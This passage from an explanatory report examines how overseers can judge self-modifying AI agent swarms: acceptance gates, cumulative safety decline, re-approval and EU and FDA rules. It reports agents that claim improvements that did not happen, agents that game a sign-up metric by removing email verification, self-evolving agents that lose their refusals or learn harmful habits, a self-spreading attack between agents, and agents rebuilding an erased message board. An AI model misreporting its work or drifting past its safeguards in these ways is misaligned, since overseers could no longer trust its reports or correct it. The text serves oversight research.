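In a pilot experiment, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's changes. The agent had six attempts to improve a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator, which the agent could not access, calculated the number of sign-ups from features of the page, such as its size and the number of steps in the process. In the first condition, the agent's own claim decided whether a change stayed. In the second, a stronger model read the files and the change and decided. In the third, the change stayed only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each condition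 ran three times.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 attempts, but 56% of its changes had no effect or reduced sign-ups. When the agent judged its own changes, all of them were kept, and sign-ups rose from 33.3 to an average peak of 95.0, then fell to 76.7 as later changes undid some of the gains. When the simulator judged the changes instead, sign-ups reached 113.0.

The stronger model was more critical than the agent, but 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. In one case it approved a clearer layout with a list of benefits, but the change made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23. It made no mistakes on a different task, in which the page had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading it. The agent still judged its own changes badly on that task, and half of those it accepted made no progress. A competent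 judge inside the swarm can therefore work well when it can see the evidence it needs. In the bridge swarm, the checker can verify a division but can't tell from the draft whether the traffic count is right.

The numbers are uncertain. The stronger model's 44% is four out of nine accepted changes. The experimenters chose how much each page feature mattered, and different choices would have produced different error rates. Park and Choi also redefined their main measure after drafting the experiment plan. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and there were none. Counting harmful changes as well makes more sense, but the result is exploratory because the definition changed after the draft.

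The simulator's record is also perfect by definition, because the same simulator was used to choose which changes to keep and to judge which were improvements. Its results also didn't vary randomly between attempts. Sign-ups on a real website would vary, and keeping every change that was followed by a good day would bring back false acceptances. An outside scorer can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed a step that verified email addresses, the simulator counted more sign-ups, but the extra users were unverified. The stronger model objected for that reason, and many website owners would too.

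In one variation, the agent learned only whether each change was kept, not how many people signed up. Sign-ups still reached 110.0 on average. Three runs are too few to show that withholding the counts has no effect, but the result suggests that limiting feedback, as REUSE requires, may not slow a system down much.

Evidence from single agents that rewrite their scaffolds supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three models revised their scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. When the models relied on their own judgement, the average score went from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, or about five tasks. When they had test results to guide them, the average rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. An outside score can help a gate reject bad edits, but improvement also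 depends on good edits being proposed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also criticise earlier work for using the same benchmark to guide the edits and to report the final score. They found that scaffolds improved this way generalised poorly to held-out tasks. The outside scorer therefore has to use tasks the agents have not practised on.

### Testing a swarm again and evolving it again

Even with fresh tasks and an outside scorer, one good result may not be repeatable. Retesting the finished swarm shows how much its score varies from one test to the next, while starting over from the original swarm and letting it change itself again shows how much the outcome of that process varies.

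Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points between evolution runs and 4 points between tests of the same swarm. With R evolution runs and m tests of each finished swarm, the average score has a standard error of

√(5²/R + 4²/(Rm))

With one evolution run and three tests, the true standard error is 5.5 points. An overseer who sees only the variation between those tests would estimate it at 2.3. Testing the same swarm a thousand times would reduce the true standard error only to 5, while three evolution runs with one test each would reduce it to 3.7 using the original number of tests.

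The experiments with PACE show that a single evolution run can be misleading. When a large improvement was available, the 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 54 points with the simple gate, with a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs. With PACE, it gained an average of 74 points, with a standard deviation of 4. One run could have made the simple gate look almost as good as PACE or far worse, and repeated tests of that run's final agent would not have shown how much the results vary between runs. A careful gate can make the process more predictable as well as prevent false acceptances.

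Evolution is usually run only once because each run takes so much computing time. One SkillOpt run on AGORA's programming benchmark took between 14.5 and 37.2 hours on two graphics processors, and Hwang and colleagues needed to produce 36 evolved swarms per benchmark. An overseer with limited computing time could compare fewer methods and run each one more than once.

The choice of tasks is a third source of uncertainty, and neither kind of repetition reduces it if the tasks stay the same. For example, AGORA's best swarm scored 74.2% on 40 GAIA questions. If those were a random sample of the questions that users ask, the choice of questions would give the score a standard error of up to about 7 points.

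How much repetition is needed depends on whether the swarm will keep changing. If the overseer plans to freeze a finished swarm and use it as it is, repeated tests on enough fresh tasks will show how good it is. If the swarm will keep changing, the overseer is relying on the process that changes it, and needs several evolution runs to judge whether that process usually produces better swarms.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

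The table lists the evidence the overseer of the bridge swarm would need to support claims of different strength. As in any test of improvement, the comparison versions and budgets should fit the claim.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This edit helped | The old and new versions answer the same fresh questions, and a rule written beforehand decides how many wins and losses are enough |
| Every edit kept in this run helped | The same comparison for each edit, with a threshold for the whole run and with test results hidden from the agents |
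| The finished swarm is better than the original | Repeated tests of both on questions that played no part in proposing or accepting edits |
| This way of changing the swarm usually helps | Several evolution runs from the same start, each with a final test on fresh questions |
| Users get more accurate answers | Any of the above, with scores based on independently verified traffic counts |

Showing that each edit passes on its own does not establish the claim about the finished swarm, because edits can interact. Testing cannot support the last claim if the checker's approval is the only measure of success.

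The overseer has to set the rule for keeping an edit before seeing any results. Suppose the overseer plans to keep an edit if a paired test on 100 questions is significant at the 5% level. The result falls just short, so the overseer adds 50 questions and tests again. The second test gives a useless edit another chance to pass, so the probability of keeping it can exceed 5%. PACE permits extra questions because its limit on that probability holds no matter when the overseer stops testing. The overseer could even change the stake between questions, as long as each stake is set before seeing the next result. But lowering the threshold after seeing some of the results would break the limit.

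The written rule should specify how many questions the overseer will use, who scores them, how to count answers that run out of time, and how many new errors are acceptable. It should also cover what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, since this will be the most common outcome for small edits. For a change in wording that costs nothing, the overseer might reasonably keep the old version and test the change again once there are more questions. If an edit fixes a serious known fault, the overseer might instead try it on a few users, with a saved copy of the old swarm ready and a date to end the trial unless the results are good enough.

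## Harm that builds up over many accepted changes

A gate judges one edit at a time, so it can accept a long series of edits that each look fine but together make the swarm worse. The damage may show up in the scores late, or never if it affects something nobody measures.

### Six reminders

In one run of *HarnessX*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to help telecom customers while following a written company policy. In rounds 2 to 6, the system accepted five edits that each added a reminder about the rules. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then slipped to 94.7% by round 6 as newer reminders conflicted with older ones. In round 7 the system added a sixth reminder, and compliance fell to 80.7%. If there were 114 conversations, which would fit these percentages, the number that complied fell by six between rounds 4 and 6 and by another 16 in round 7.

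The reviewing agent noted a warning sign, that all five earlier edits were of the same type, but approved the sixth because most forecasts about the earlier ones had come true and the records listed no newly broken tasks. It had instructions to stop repeating a type of edit if fewer than 40% of the recent forecasts for that type had come true. For the reminders, the figure was 91%. The rule guarded only against repeating edits that failed, and the reminders had seemed to work.

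The system recovered once its planning step identified the accumulation of similar edits as the problem. It replaced the conflicting reminders with a structural change, and by round 9 compliance was back at 99.1%.

### Why the gate missed the decline

The gate is supposed to reject any edit that breaks a task the agent used to solve, but a task passes if the agent succeeds in one of two attempts, so the gate can miss a decline. Suppose each new reminder lowers the agent's chance of solving each task on a single attempt by ten percentage points.

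| Reminders added | Success on one attempt | Solved in at least one of two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 85% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 55% | 79.8% |

The first reminder lowers the score on the gate's measure by two points, which could easily be noise, and the fourth lowers it by eight. Customers get only one attempt, so each reminder harms them by the same amount.

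The two attempts explain why the early harm was hard to see, but not how an edit that broke about 16 tasks got through. *HarnessX* describes the gate in two ways. In one, the system runs the edited agent before deciding whether to accept the edit. In the published algorithm, the next full run comes only after the decision, so the gate would have accepted the sixth reminder before a full run could show what it broke. The second description fits the telecom run better.

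The system also ignored changes of up to 5% in the number of tasks solved from one round to the next, and it listed newly broken tasks by comparing each round only with the one before. The drop from 100% to 94.7% took two rounds, so each step may have been small enough to ignore. Comparing round 6 with round 4 would have shown the whole loss.

### One version for all tasks, or several

Edits can also conflict because different tasks need different behaviour. On GAIA, an agent using GPT-5.4 never improved on its starting score of 73.8% (76 of 103 questions). By the end of 15 rounds, it had fallen to 49.5% (51 questions) through edits that each seemed to do little harm. On software repairs, the same model's score rose from 45.5% to 63.6% in three rounds, then fell to 50.9% over the next two. The main results in *HarnessX* give the best round of each run, so they show an 18-point gain on software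 repairs and no change on GAIA.

The alternative is to keep several versions. When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, the system keeps the old version and adds a new one with the edit. It sends each question to the version with the best record on similar questions, and tests an edit only on the questions that its version handles. With this method, GPT-5.4 ended at its best GAIA score, 87.4%, and used a quarter fewer tokens than it did with a single version.

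Like the system's other gains, these scores come from the same questions that guided the edits. Here the system also used its past results on those questions to choose a version for each. A new question goes to the version with the best overall record, so it doesn't benefit from the specialised ones. The 87.4% is therefore a poor guide to how the agent would do on new questions.

Separate versions also mean more work for an overseer. If the bridge swarm had one version for bridges with official traffic counts and another for bridges without, the overseer would have two constitutions and two sets of teammate profiles to keep track of. A correction to one version would not reach the other unless somebody copied it.

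### Finding the edits responsible

When a score has fallen after a series of edits, undoing one edit at a time to see whether the score recovers can mislead, even with only two edits. Suppose the bridge swarm adopts edits A and B, and its score falls from 80 to 70.

In one case, edit A adds an instruction for the searcher to round traffic counts to the nearest thousand, and edit B adds the same instruction for the chair. Rounding hides small differences between bridges, so the swarm gets some close comparisons wrong. If the overseer undoes only one edit, the other agent still rounds and the errors remain, so each edit looks harmless.

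In another case, A and B are the two doubling instructions from the earlier example. Each corrects some answers on its own, but together they count the traffic twice. Undoing either one raises the score, so both look harmful, although each would be useful alone.

| Edits in place | Score with the rounding edits | Score with the doubling edits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| Only A | 70 | 85 |
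| Only B | 70 | 85 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

The overseer has to test the version with neither edit as well. The interaction between the edits is then

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

where v is the score. It is +10 for the rounding edits, because the second adds no harm to the first. It is −20 for the doubling edits, which should have brought the score to 90 if their separate gains had added up.

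The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation, divides the total change among the edits. It considers every order in which the edits could have arrived and gives each edit the average change it makes when it joins. For n edits,

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(earlier edits and i) − v(earlier edits)]

A rounding edit lowers the score by ten points if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two effects, is −5. A doubling edit raises the score by five points if it comes first and lowers it by 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is also −5. In both cases, the values of the two edits add up to the ten points lost, but the overseer should undo both rounding edits and only one of the doubling edits. Shapley values can help rate the agents that propose edits, but the overseer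 needs the scores for the combinations of edits to decide which ones to undo.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of edits. Six reminders can be combined in 64 ways, and running 114 conversations twice for each combination would take 14,592 conversations. Twenty edits can be combined in more than a million ways. The overseer could estimate their Shapley values from 50 random orders, but this could still mean testing 952 versions, and noise in each score would make the differences between versions harder to measure. Some combinations also can't exist, since instructions for a second searcher require a second searcher.

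Searching the saved versions for the round in which the score fell takes far fewer tests. But in the telecom run, this search would identify the sixth reminder as the cause, when it might have been harmless without the other five. When a task breaks, *HarnessX* lists all the edits from the previous round as possible joint causes, without separating their effects. The telecom repair did not require separating them because it replaced all the reminders. When edits are easy to rewrite, replacing them all may be more sensible than working out which one was at fault.

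### Losing safety while getting better at the work

These gates check whether tasks succeed, so an edit can pass them and still make a swarm more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when a system's changes to itself have unintended and undesirable results, even if nobody attacks it. They tested systems that change their model, memory, tools or workflow, most of which were single agents.

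Training a model on its own output gradually made it less safe. In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself programming tasks and learns from solving them. Its share of safe responses fell gradually over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues found that safety can fall this way even when the training data contains nothing openly harmful. After training itself, SEAgent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

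Memory had a large effect on refusals without any change to the weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, initially refused 99.4% of the requests for harmful code in a safety benchmark. It then spent three rounds on software repairs and wrote down strategies. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Repeating the test with equally long notes on an unrelated subject would show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or any long text would have done so.

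A second memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings, then gave the agent a new request for which the shortcut was wrong. In one case, an agent with a record of successfully reassuring patients told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, 71.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the same models had no memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the result measures how readily models follow a misleading record but not how often such records arise.

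In one simulation, an agent that dealt with customers for 100 rounds learned a harmful habit on its own. Its safety was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to link refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Each safety test used only ten questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, harm from an agent's memory may build up too quickly for an overseer to see a trend.

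The tool experiments are weaker evidence about change. Agents created a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The paper's introduction says over 76%, but that is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o. In another test, none of the six models refused more than 7.28% of software projects with hidden malicious code. Neither test compares an agent before and after a period of change, so the results show a weakness that self-modification can make permanent, but they don't show that agents became less safe over time.

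### An innocent-looking structure

The workflow experiment is the most relevant to swarms, because it changed how several model calls fit together. AFlow searched over 20 iterations for the arrangement that solved the most programming problems. It started with a single call and ended with three independent attempts, followed by a step that picks the best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

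No step in the new workflow mentions safety. Shao and colleagues found that the selecting step tends to prefer the more detailed answer, which can also be the more harmful one. Simple arithmetic supports their explanation. If each attempt refuses independently with probability 0.363, and the selecting step passes on a refusal only when all three attempts refuse, the workflow refuses

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

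of requests, close to the observed 5.6%. If it instead refused whenever any attempt did, it would refuse about 74%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, but the calculation shows how much depends on the rule for combining answers. A bridge swarm that drafts three answers and submits the fullest would lose warnings in a similar way if the drafts with warnings were shorter.

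The researchers also tried simple remedies. They told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, and gave AFlow's selection step an instruction to consider safety.

| System and measure | Before | After the changes | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Constructed histories: unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
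| AFlow's workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. A warning about unsafe projects had a much larger effect with tools, raising the rate at which one model refused malicious software from 7.28% to 69.0%. The warning's usefulness also depends on how many safe projects it makes the agent refuse.

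An overseer can require that refusals and warnings not get worse, but must compare each new version with one far enough back. Suppose the bridge swarm flags 98% of its estimates, and the gate allows each edit to lower that share by up to two points. After 20 accepted edits, the share could be down to 58%. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety mechanisms that weaken a little with each version. The loss of a mechanism may not show up in a comparison with the previous version, but may be clear in a comparison with the version ten steps back. A gate that limits the total loss since the original version would prevent this.

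### What changes in a group of agents

Lin and colleagues survey how attackers, or ordinary selection for performance, could make self-modifying systems unsafe. They describe most of their analysis, including the part on groups of agents, as theoretical. Their case studies cover two personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes learns after every interaction and exempts the files it generates from security scans. All 40 hostile inputs they tested on it left a lasting change.

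A harmful change can spread between agents when they share notes or skills. The survey cites an experiment with a self-copying attack called ClawWorm, which succeeded in 64.5% of 1,800 trials. If each exposure had the same chance of success, an infected agent that exposed one other agent would infect 0.645 agents on average, and the outbreak would tend to die out. If it exposed two, the average would be 1.29, and the outbreak could grow. An edit that adds one more link between agents can therefore allow a contained problem to spread.

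Lin and colleagues also warn that a group can become less safe even though each member seems safe enough when tested alone. They call this a Simpson's paradox of safety, after the statistical effect in which a trend found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. The bridge swarm could produce a literal example with two searchers, one careful and one fast.

| | Careful searcher flags | Fast searcher flags | Work done by the fast searcher | Whole swarm flags |
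|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | 95% of estimates | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| After the edits | 96% of estimates | 65% | 80% | 71% |

Both searchers have improved, but the chair now sends most of the work to the fast one. Testing each agent separately would show progress even though users received fewer warnings. The overseer has to measure the swarm's answers, weighted by how the swarm divides the work.

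The survey also predicts tipping points. If successful agents produce more copies of themselves, an unsafe type might stay rare for a long time and then take over. This prediction rests on an analogy with single agents and comes without a measured threshold, so an overseer can't use it to set an alarm level. The survey has a stronger basis for warning that some defences assume faulty agents do not adapt. A voting rule that works against a fixed set of bad agents may fail once agents learn which proposals win votes.

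### The argument about closed societies

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that a society of agents cannot simultaneously keep changing itself, remain closed to the outside and keep its safety constant. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another.

The argument starts with a standard, π*, which gives every possible output the probability it would have if the agents behaved as people want. In round t, the agents produce outputs with probabilities P. The loss of safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

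D = Σ π*(z) log(π*(z)/P(z))

summed over all outputs z. It is zero when the agents match the standard, and large when they rarely produce outputs that the standard favours.

In each round, the agents generate N outputs, possibly filter them by their own criteria, and train only on what remains. The society is closed if its next state Θ depends only on its current state, with no new information about the standard. The data processing inequality, which also limits what messages between agents can convey, then gives

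I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t))

so the agents' information about the standard can't increase.

Rare kinds of safe output can be missing from the training samples. If a kind of output has probability q, the probability that none of N samples contains it is (1 − q)ᴺ. Suppose the bridge swarm's searcher should warn users when a bridge has closed, and such warnings make up one in 10,000 of its outputs. A training set of 1,000 outputs would contain no such warning 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that if the set also contains nothing similar, training makes the behaviour less likely on average. The next training set is then even more likely to lack it. As the behaviour fades, either unsafe outputs replace it or the agents produce a narrower range of safe ones. According to the paper, both increase D.

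### Testing the premises

The inequality allows the agents' information to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that safety must decline. It is also trivial unless there is some uncertainty about the standard, π*. If π* is fixed, as in the paper's definition, both sides are zero. And agents can get better at following a standard without learning anything new about what people want. For example, the bridge swarm's constitution might already require a flag on every estimate, while the agents comply only 60% of the time. Practising among themselves until they comply 95% of the time would make them safer.

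The theorem about rare behaviour has a stronger basis, but it assumes that some safe behaviour is already rare enough for the samples to miss it often, and it doesn't prove that every closed society reaches that stage. Even in a society that does, the total divergence, D, can fall. Suppose the standard is 10% warnings and 90% ordinary safe answers, while the agents produce 1% warnings, 50% ordinary safe answers and 49% unsafe ones. If their own filter removes most of the unsafe answers, they might move to 0.5% warnings, 90% ordinary safe answers and 9.5% unsafe ones. D would then fall from 0.76 to 0.30, even though warnings had halved.

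D is also a questionable measure of safety. Agents that always gave the same harmless reply would be useless rather than dangerous, but their divergence would be infinite if the standard called for any other reply. Agents that matched the standard 99% of the time and did something catastrophic the other 1% would have a divergence of only about 0.01.

The assumption about training applies to weights, but Meta-Team and many other swarms change text files, and a written rule about closed bridges does not fade from disuse. The agents may delete it, contradict it or stop reading it, but the argument doesn't show that they must. A closed swarm could also keep a locked copy of its original rules and model and reset itself whenever it strays too far. Wang and colleagues themselves propose such resets. Resets bring in no new outside information, so the swarm would remain closed by the paper's definition.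 They would limit the decline but undo some of the changes, so whether the impossibility holds depends on how much change "continuous self-evolution" requires.

### What Moltbook and the experiments add

In one of the paper's cases from Moltbook, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote scriptures. In another, agents joined a thread about destroying human civilisation and added details to the plan. In a third, another agent proposed replacing English with 256 symbols, and others began to extend the system.

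These posts are poor evidence about closed societies, because Moltbook is not clearly closed. In one case, the paper attributes the opening post to a user who urged AIs to go on strike. The paper also presents selected examples without counting how often agents objected to such posts or ignored them. In a case it classes as collusion, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and others warned against using it and recommended replacing it, as a careful person would.

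Wang and colleagues ran two self-modifying systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds, one that trained its weights and one that accumulated memories. They tested both with 50 harmful requests, using a method designed to overcome refusals, and with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the system that trained its weights, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The system that accumulated memories became vulnerable more slowly but lost more accuracy on the misconception questions.

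This agrees with the decline that Shao and colleagues measured, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues tested two closed systems, but no matching system with outside feedback. The decline might come from isolation, from training on a narrow set of tasks or from the growing amount of text in memory. Running the same systems with a small amount of outside safety feedback would help separate these explanations.

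### What outside feedback can change

The inequality no longer applies once information about the standard comes in from outside, and the agents can then learn more about what people want. Outside feedback helps with this only if it contains such information. AFlow received outside feedback in every iteration from running its programs, but its refusals still fell because the feedback covered only whether the programs worked. In the July 2026 incident, an outside scorer even gave agents a motive for the attack. Verified traffic counts can make the bridge swarm more accurate without giving it any information about when to warn users.

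Wang and colleagues propose several remedies but do not test them. An outside verifier could remove unsafe material before the agents learn from it, and people could review a sample of the outputs. Real-world data could correct false beliefs that the agents have reinforced in one another. Two of the other proposals, making outputs more random and having agents periodically forget, add no outside information. Forgetting could also erase a rare safety lesson along with the errors.

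Human review of random samples has trouble with rare cases, as the agents' own training does. If one output in 10,000 should contain a warning about a closed bridge, a reviewer who reads 300 outputs has only a 3% chance of seeing such a case. The overseer can do much better by testing the swarm with questions about ten closed bridges after every few edits, using different bridges each time, and returning any missed warnings to the swarm as errors to correct.

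## Which changes need fresh approval

Suppose the overseer approves the bridge swarm in March, after reading its constitution and testing the swarm on 200 questions. In April the checker moves to a cheaper model. In May two specialists replace the searcher, and in June a new agent takes over as chair. Meanwhile, the agents rewrite the constitution one line at a time. Every edit passes the acceptance gate. By September none of the original members or rules remain, but the swarm has the same name and users. No single edit clearly ended the March approval, but it is hard to believe the approval still covers this swarm.

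The case resembles the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced all its planks one by one. The overseer faces the narrower question of whether the evidence behind the March approval is still a good reason to use the swarm.

### Three tests of an old approval

The strictest test requires fresh approval whenever any part of the swarm changes. Software can apply it in seconds by comparing every stored file, model name and permission with the approved version. But correcting a spelling mistake then ends the approval, just as removing the checker's veto does. The test also misses changes outside the stored files. If a provider updates a model without renaming it, or a trusted website starts to publish estimates, the swarm's answers can get worse even though its parts look the same.

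A more permissive test is unbroken recorded descent, in which approval passes from each version to the next as long as the record contains every edit and an agent with the right permission made each one. This helps an overseer trace how the swarm reached its present state, but it doesn't limit how far the swarm can change. The telecom agent in *HarnessX* ended up with six conflicting reminders through properly recorded edits. If somebody copies the swarm in June and the copies develop separately, both can also keep the approval, even if one flags its estimates and the other has stopped.

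The third test is whether the swarm still behaves the same within stated limits. In March, the overseer might require at least 75% correct answers on fresh questions and a warning on at least 95% of estimates. This test comes closest to what the overseer cares about, but the result depends on how sameness is measured. A report by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, presents two approaches for modified general-purpose models. One is to compare capability profiles or individual answers directly, and the other is to use indirect measures of how the model was altered. Comparing profiles and comparing individual answers can give different results, because many answers may change while the score stays the same.

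Behaviour tests, like reviews of random samples, can miss rare failures. They also miss powers that the swarm has gained but not yet used, as the last row of this table shows.

| Change since the approval | Same parts | Recorded descent | Same tested behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent corrects a spelling mistake in its instructions | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A provider updates a model without renaming it | Passes | Passes | Fails if the answers get worse than the limits allow |
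| Twenty recorded edits each remove a few warnings | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Somebody rebuilds the March version from its files, without its history | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The checker gains permission to send email but sends none during the tests | Fails | Passes | Passes |

It therefore seems sensible to apply the same-parts test to permissions and the few other parts where any change matters, and the behaviour test to everything else. The overseer can then use the record of descent to help decide what to test again.

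### Version records in Swarm Skills

Zhang, Dou and colleagues (2026) propose a format for such records in *Swarm Skills*. The format stores how a swarm works as a folder of text files that describe the roles, the workflow and limits such as a token budget. Later changes go into a separate file as patches. Each patch records the problem that prompted it, the change to make, and scores for its usefulness. The original files stay the same, so an overseer can see what the agents have added since the last approved version and easily remove a bad patch.

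The score of a patch is

S = w_E E + w_U U + w_F F

where the w's are weights. E is effectiveness, which starts at 0.5 and follows the results of tasks that used the patch. U is how often the lead agent adopts the patch, and F is freshness, which halves every 90 days in the example given. Patches with low scores sink to the bottom of the text that the agents read, and the agents eventually ignore them.

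Both E and F can be misleading. If the swarm solves 80% of its tasks with or without a patch, a useless patch will have an effectiveness of about 0.8. And as F falls, a rule can stop applying without anyone deciding to drop it. Suppose the three weights are equal, the agents ignore patches that score below 0.6, and one patch tells the bridge swarm to warn users about closed bridges. With E = 0.8, U = 0.6 and F = 1, the patch scores 0.8. After 180 days, F is 0.25 and the score is 0.55. The warnings then stop even though the rule is still in the file, and an overseer who reviews only new patches would not notice.

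Once the patch file holds about ten patches, the system can use three more operations. SIMPLIFY has a language model delete, merge, reword or keep patches. REBUILD writes the patches into the main files, archives the previous version and empties the patch file. ROLLBACK restores any archived version.

REBUILD is a natural point for fresh approval because it can reword every role and rule at once. SIMPLIFY can delete a safeguard, even though it looks like routine cleanup. *Swarm Skills* mentions archiving only as part of REBUILD, so an overseer should also save a copy before each SIMPLIFY.

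The evidence for the design is one case study of a travel-planning swarm with five roles. Its budget reviewer also wrote social media posts, and the system proposed giving the posts to a sixth agent. Although Zhang, Dou and colleagues present the method as needing no human oversight, their software asked the user to approve this change before rebuilding the swarm. The case study includes no measurements, so it doesn't show whether the larger swarm planned better trips, and nobody had to use ROLLBACK.

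### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring files does not reverse what the swarm did before the rollback. Suppose the bridge swarm answers 96 questions a day and an edit makes 5% of its answers wrong. If the overseer notices after five days and restores the old version, users still have about 24 wrong answers, and some may have acted on them. A rollback doesn't undo payments, emails or published files either. The overseer can send corrections or ask for the money back, but only with a log of what went out and to whom, kept where a rollback does not erase it.

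Information can also survive outside the restored version. An agent may have written notes to a shared folder or a website, and the restored agents may read them and repeat the mistake. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within about two days after the company erased the old one. In *Swarm Skills*, copying a folder to another system also copies its patches, so restoring the original does not remove a harmful patch from the other copies.

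The old version may also fail because conditions have changed since it last ran. A website may have a new layout, or the provider may have withdrawn the model that the March checker used. Restoring the old files also removes later corrections, perhaps including a security fix. If the swarm still receives the feedback that led to the harmful edit, it may well make the same edit again. The overseer can reduce this risk by keeping a record of rejected edits, with the reasons for rejecting them, that the gate checks new edits against.

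Prevention works better than rollback for actions that nobody can reverse. For example, a newly edited swarm could draft emails for a week without permission to send them.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act requires fresh approval when a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, needs a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

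The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed. *Article 43* requires a new assessment for such a change.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act exempts from fresh approval some changes to systems that continue to learn, which *Recital 128* defines as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. The provider must have determined these changes at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them beforehand.

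These duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The postponement did not change the definition of a substantial modification.

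*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the definition to a retailer's system for ranking job applicants. The change is probably substantial if the retailer also uses the system to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, and this was not foreseen in the original assessment. Routine retraining, new scoring weights and a newer underlying model are harder to classify. Schnurr warns against reading the definition so broadly that it discourages companies from improving their systems. He wrote the paper for a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the work.

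A change that nobody listed therefore doesn't need a new assessment if it affects neither compliance nor purpose. But somebody has to judge this for each change, and a self-modifying swarm may make dozens a day. The provider could instead write a broad initial assessment that permits, say, any rewording that keeps error rates within stated limits for every group of applicants. It is unclear whether a limit on results counts as determining the changes in advance. Adding an agent with an unforeseen role would be even harder to fit under the exemption.

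Changes that are harmless on their own are also difficult to regulate under the Act. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the ratings to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An update planned in advance makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives ratings that differ from those it was tested on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The combined risk has changed, even though there may have been no substantial modification to either system.

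According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, draft guidelines published by the European Commission in 2026 treat linked systems that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, including agents that coordinate their actions. This rule is about which systems count as high-risk, but if a swarm is one system for that purpose, it would make sense to judge its modifications as a whole too. It would still be unclear who is responsible when several companies supply the agents.

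A general-purpose swarm may have no initial assessment to compare changes with. It could start helping with hiring because its agents found that useful for a broader task, without anyone deciding to use it that way. Schnurr finds the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases because it assumes a deliberate choice.

### The American plan for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers request approval of future changes along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk,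 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

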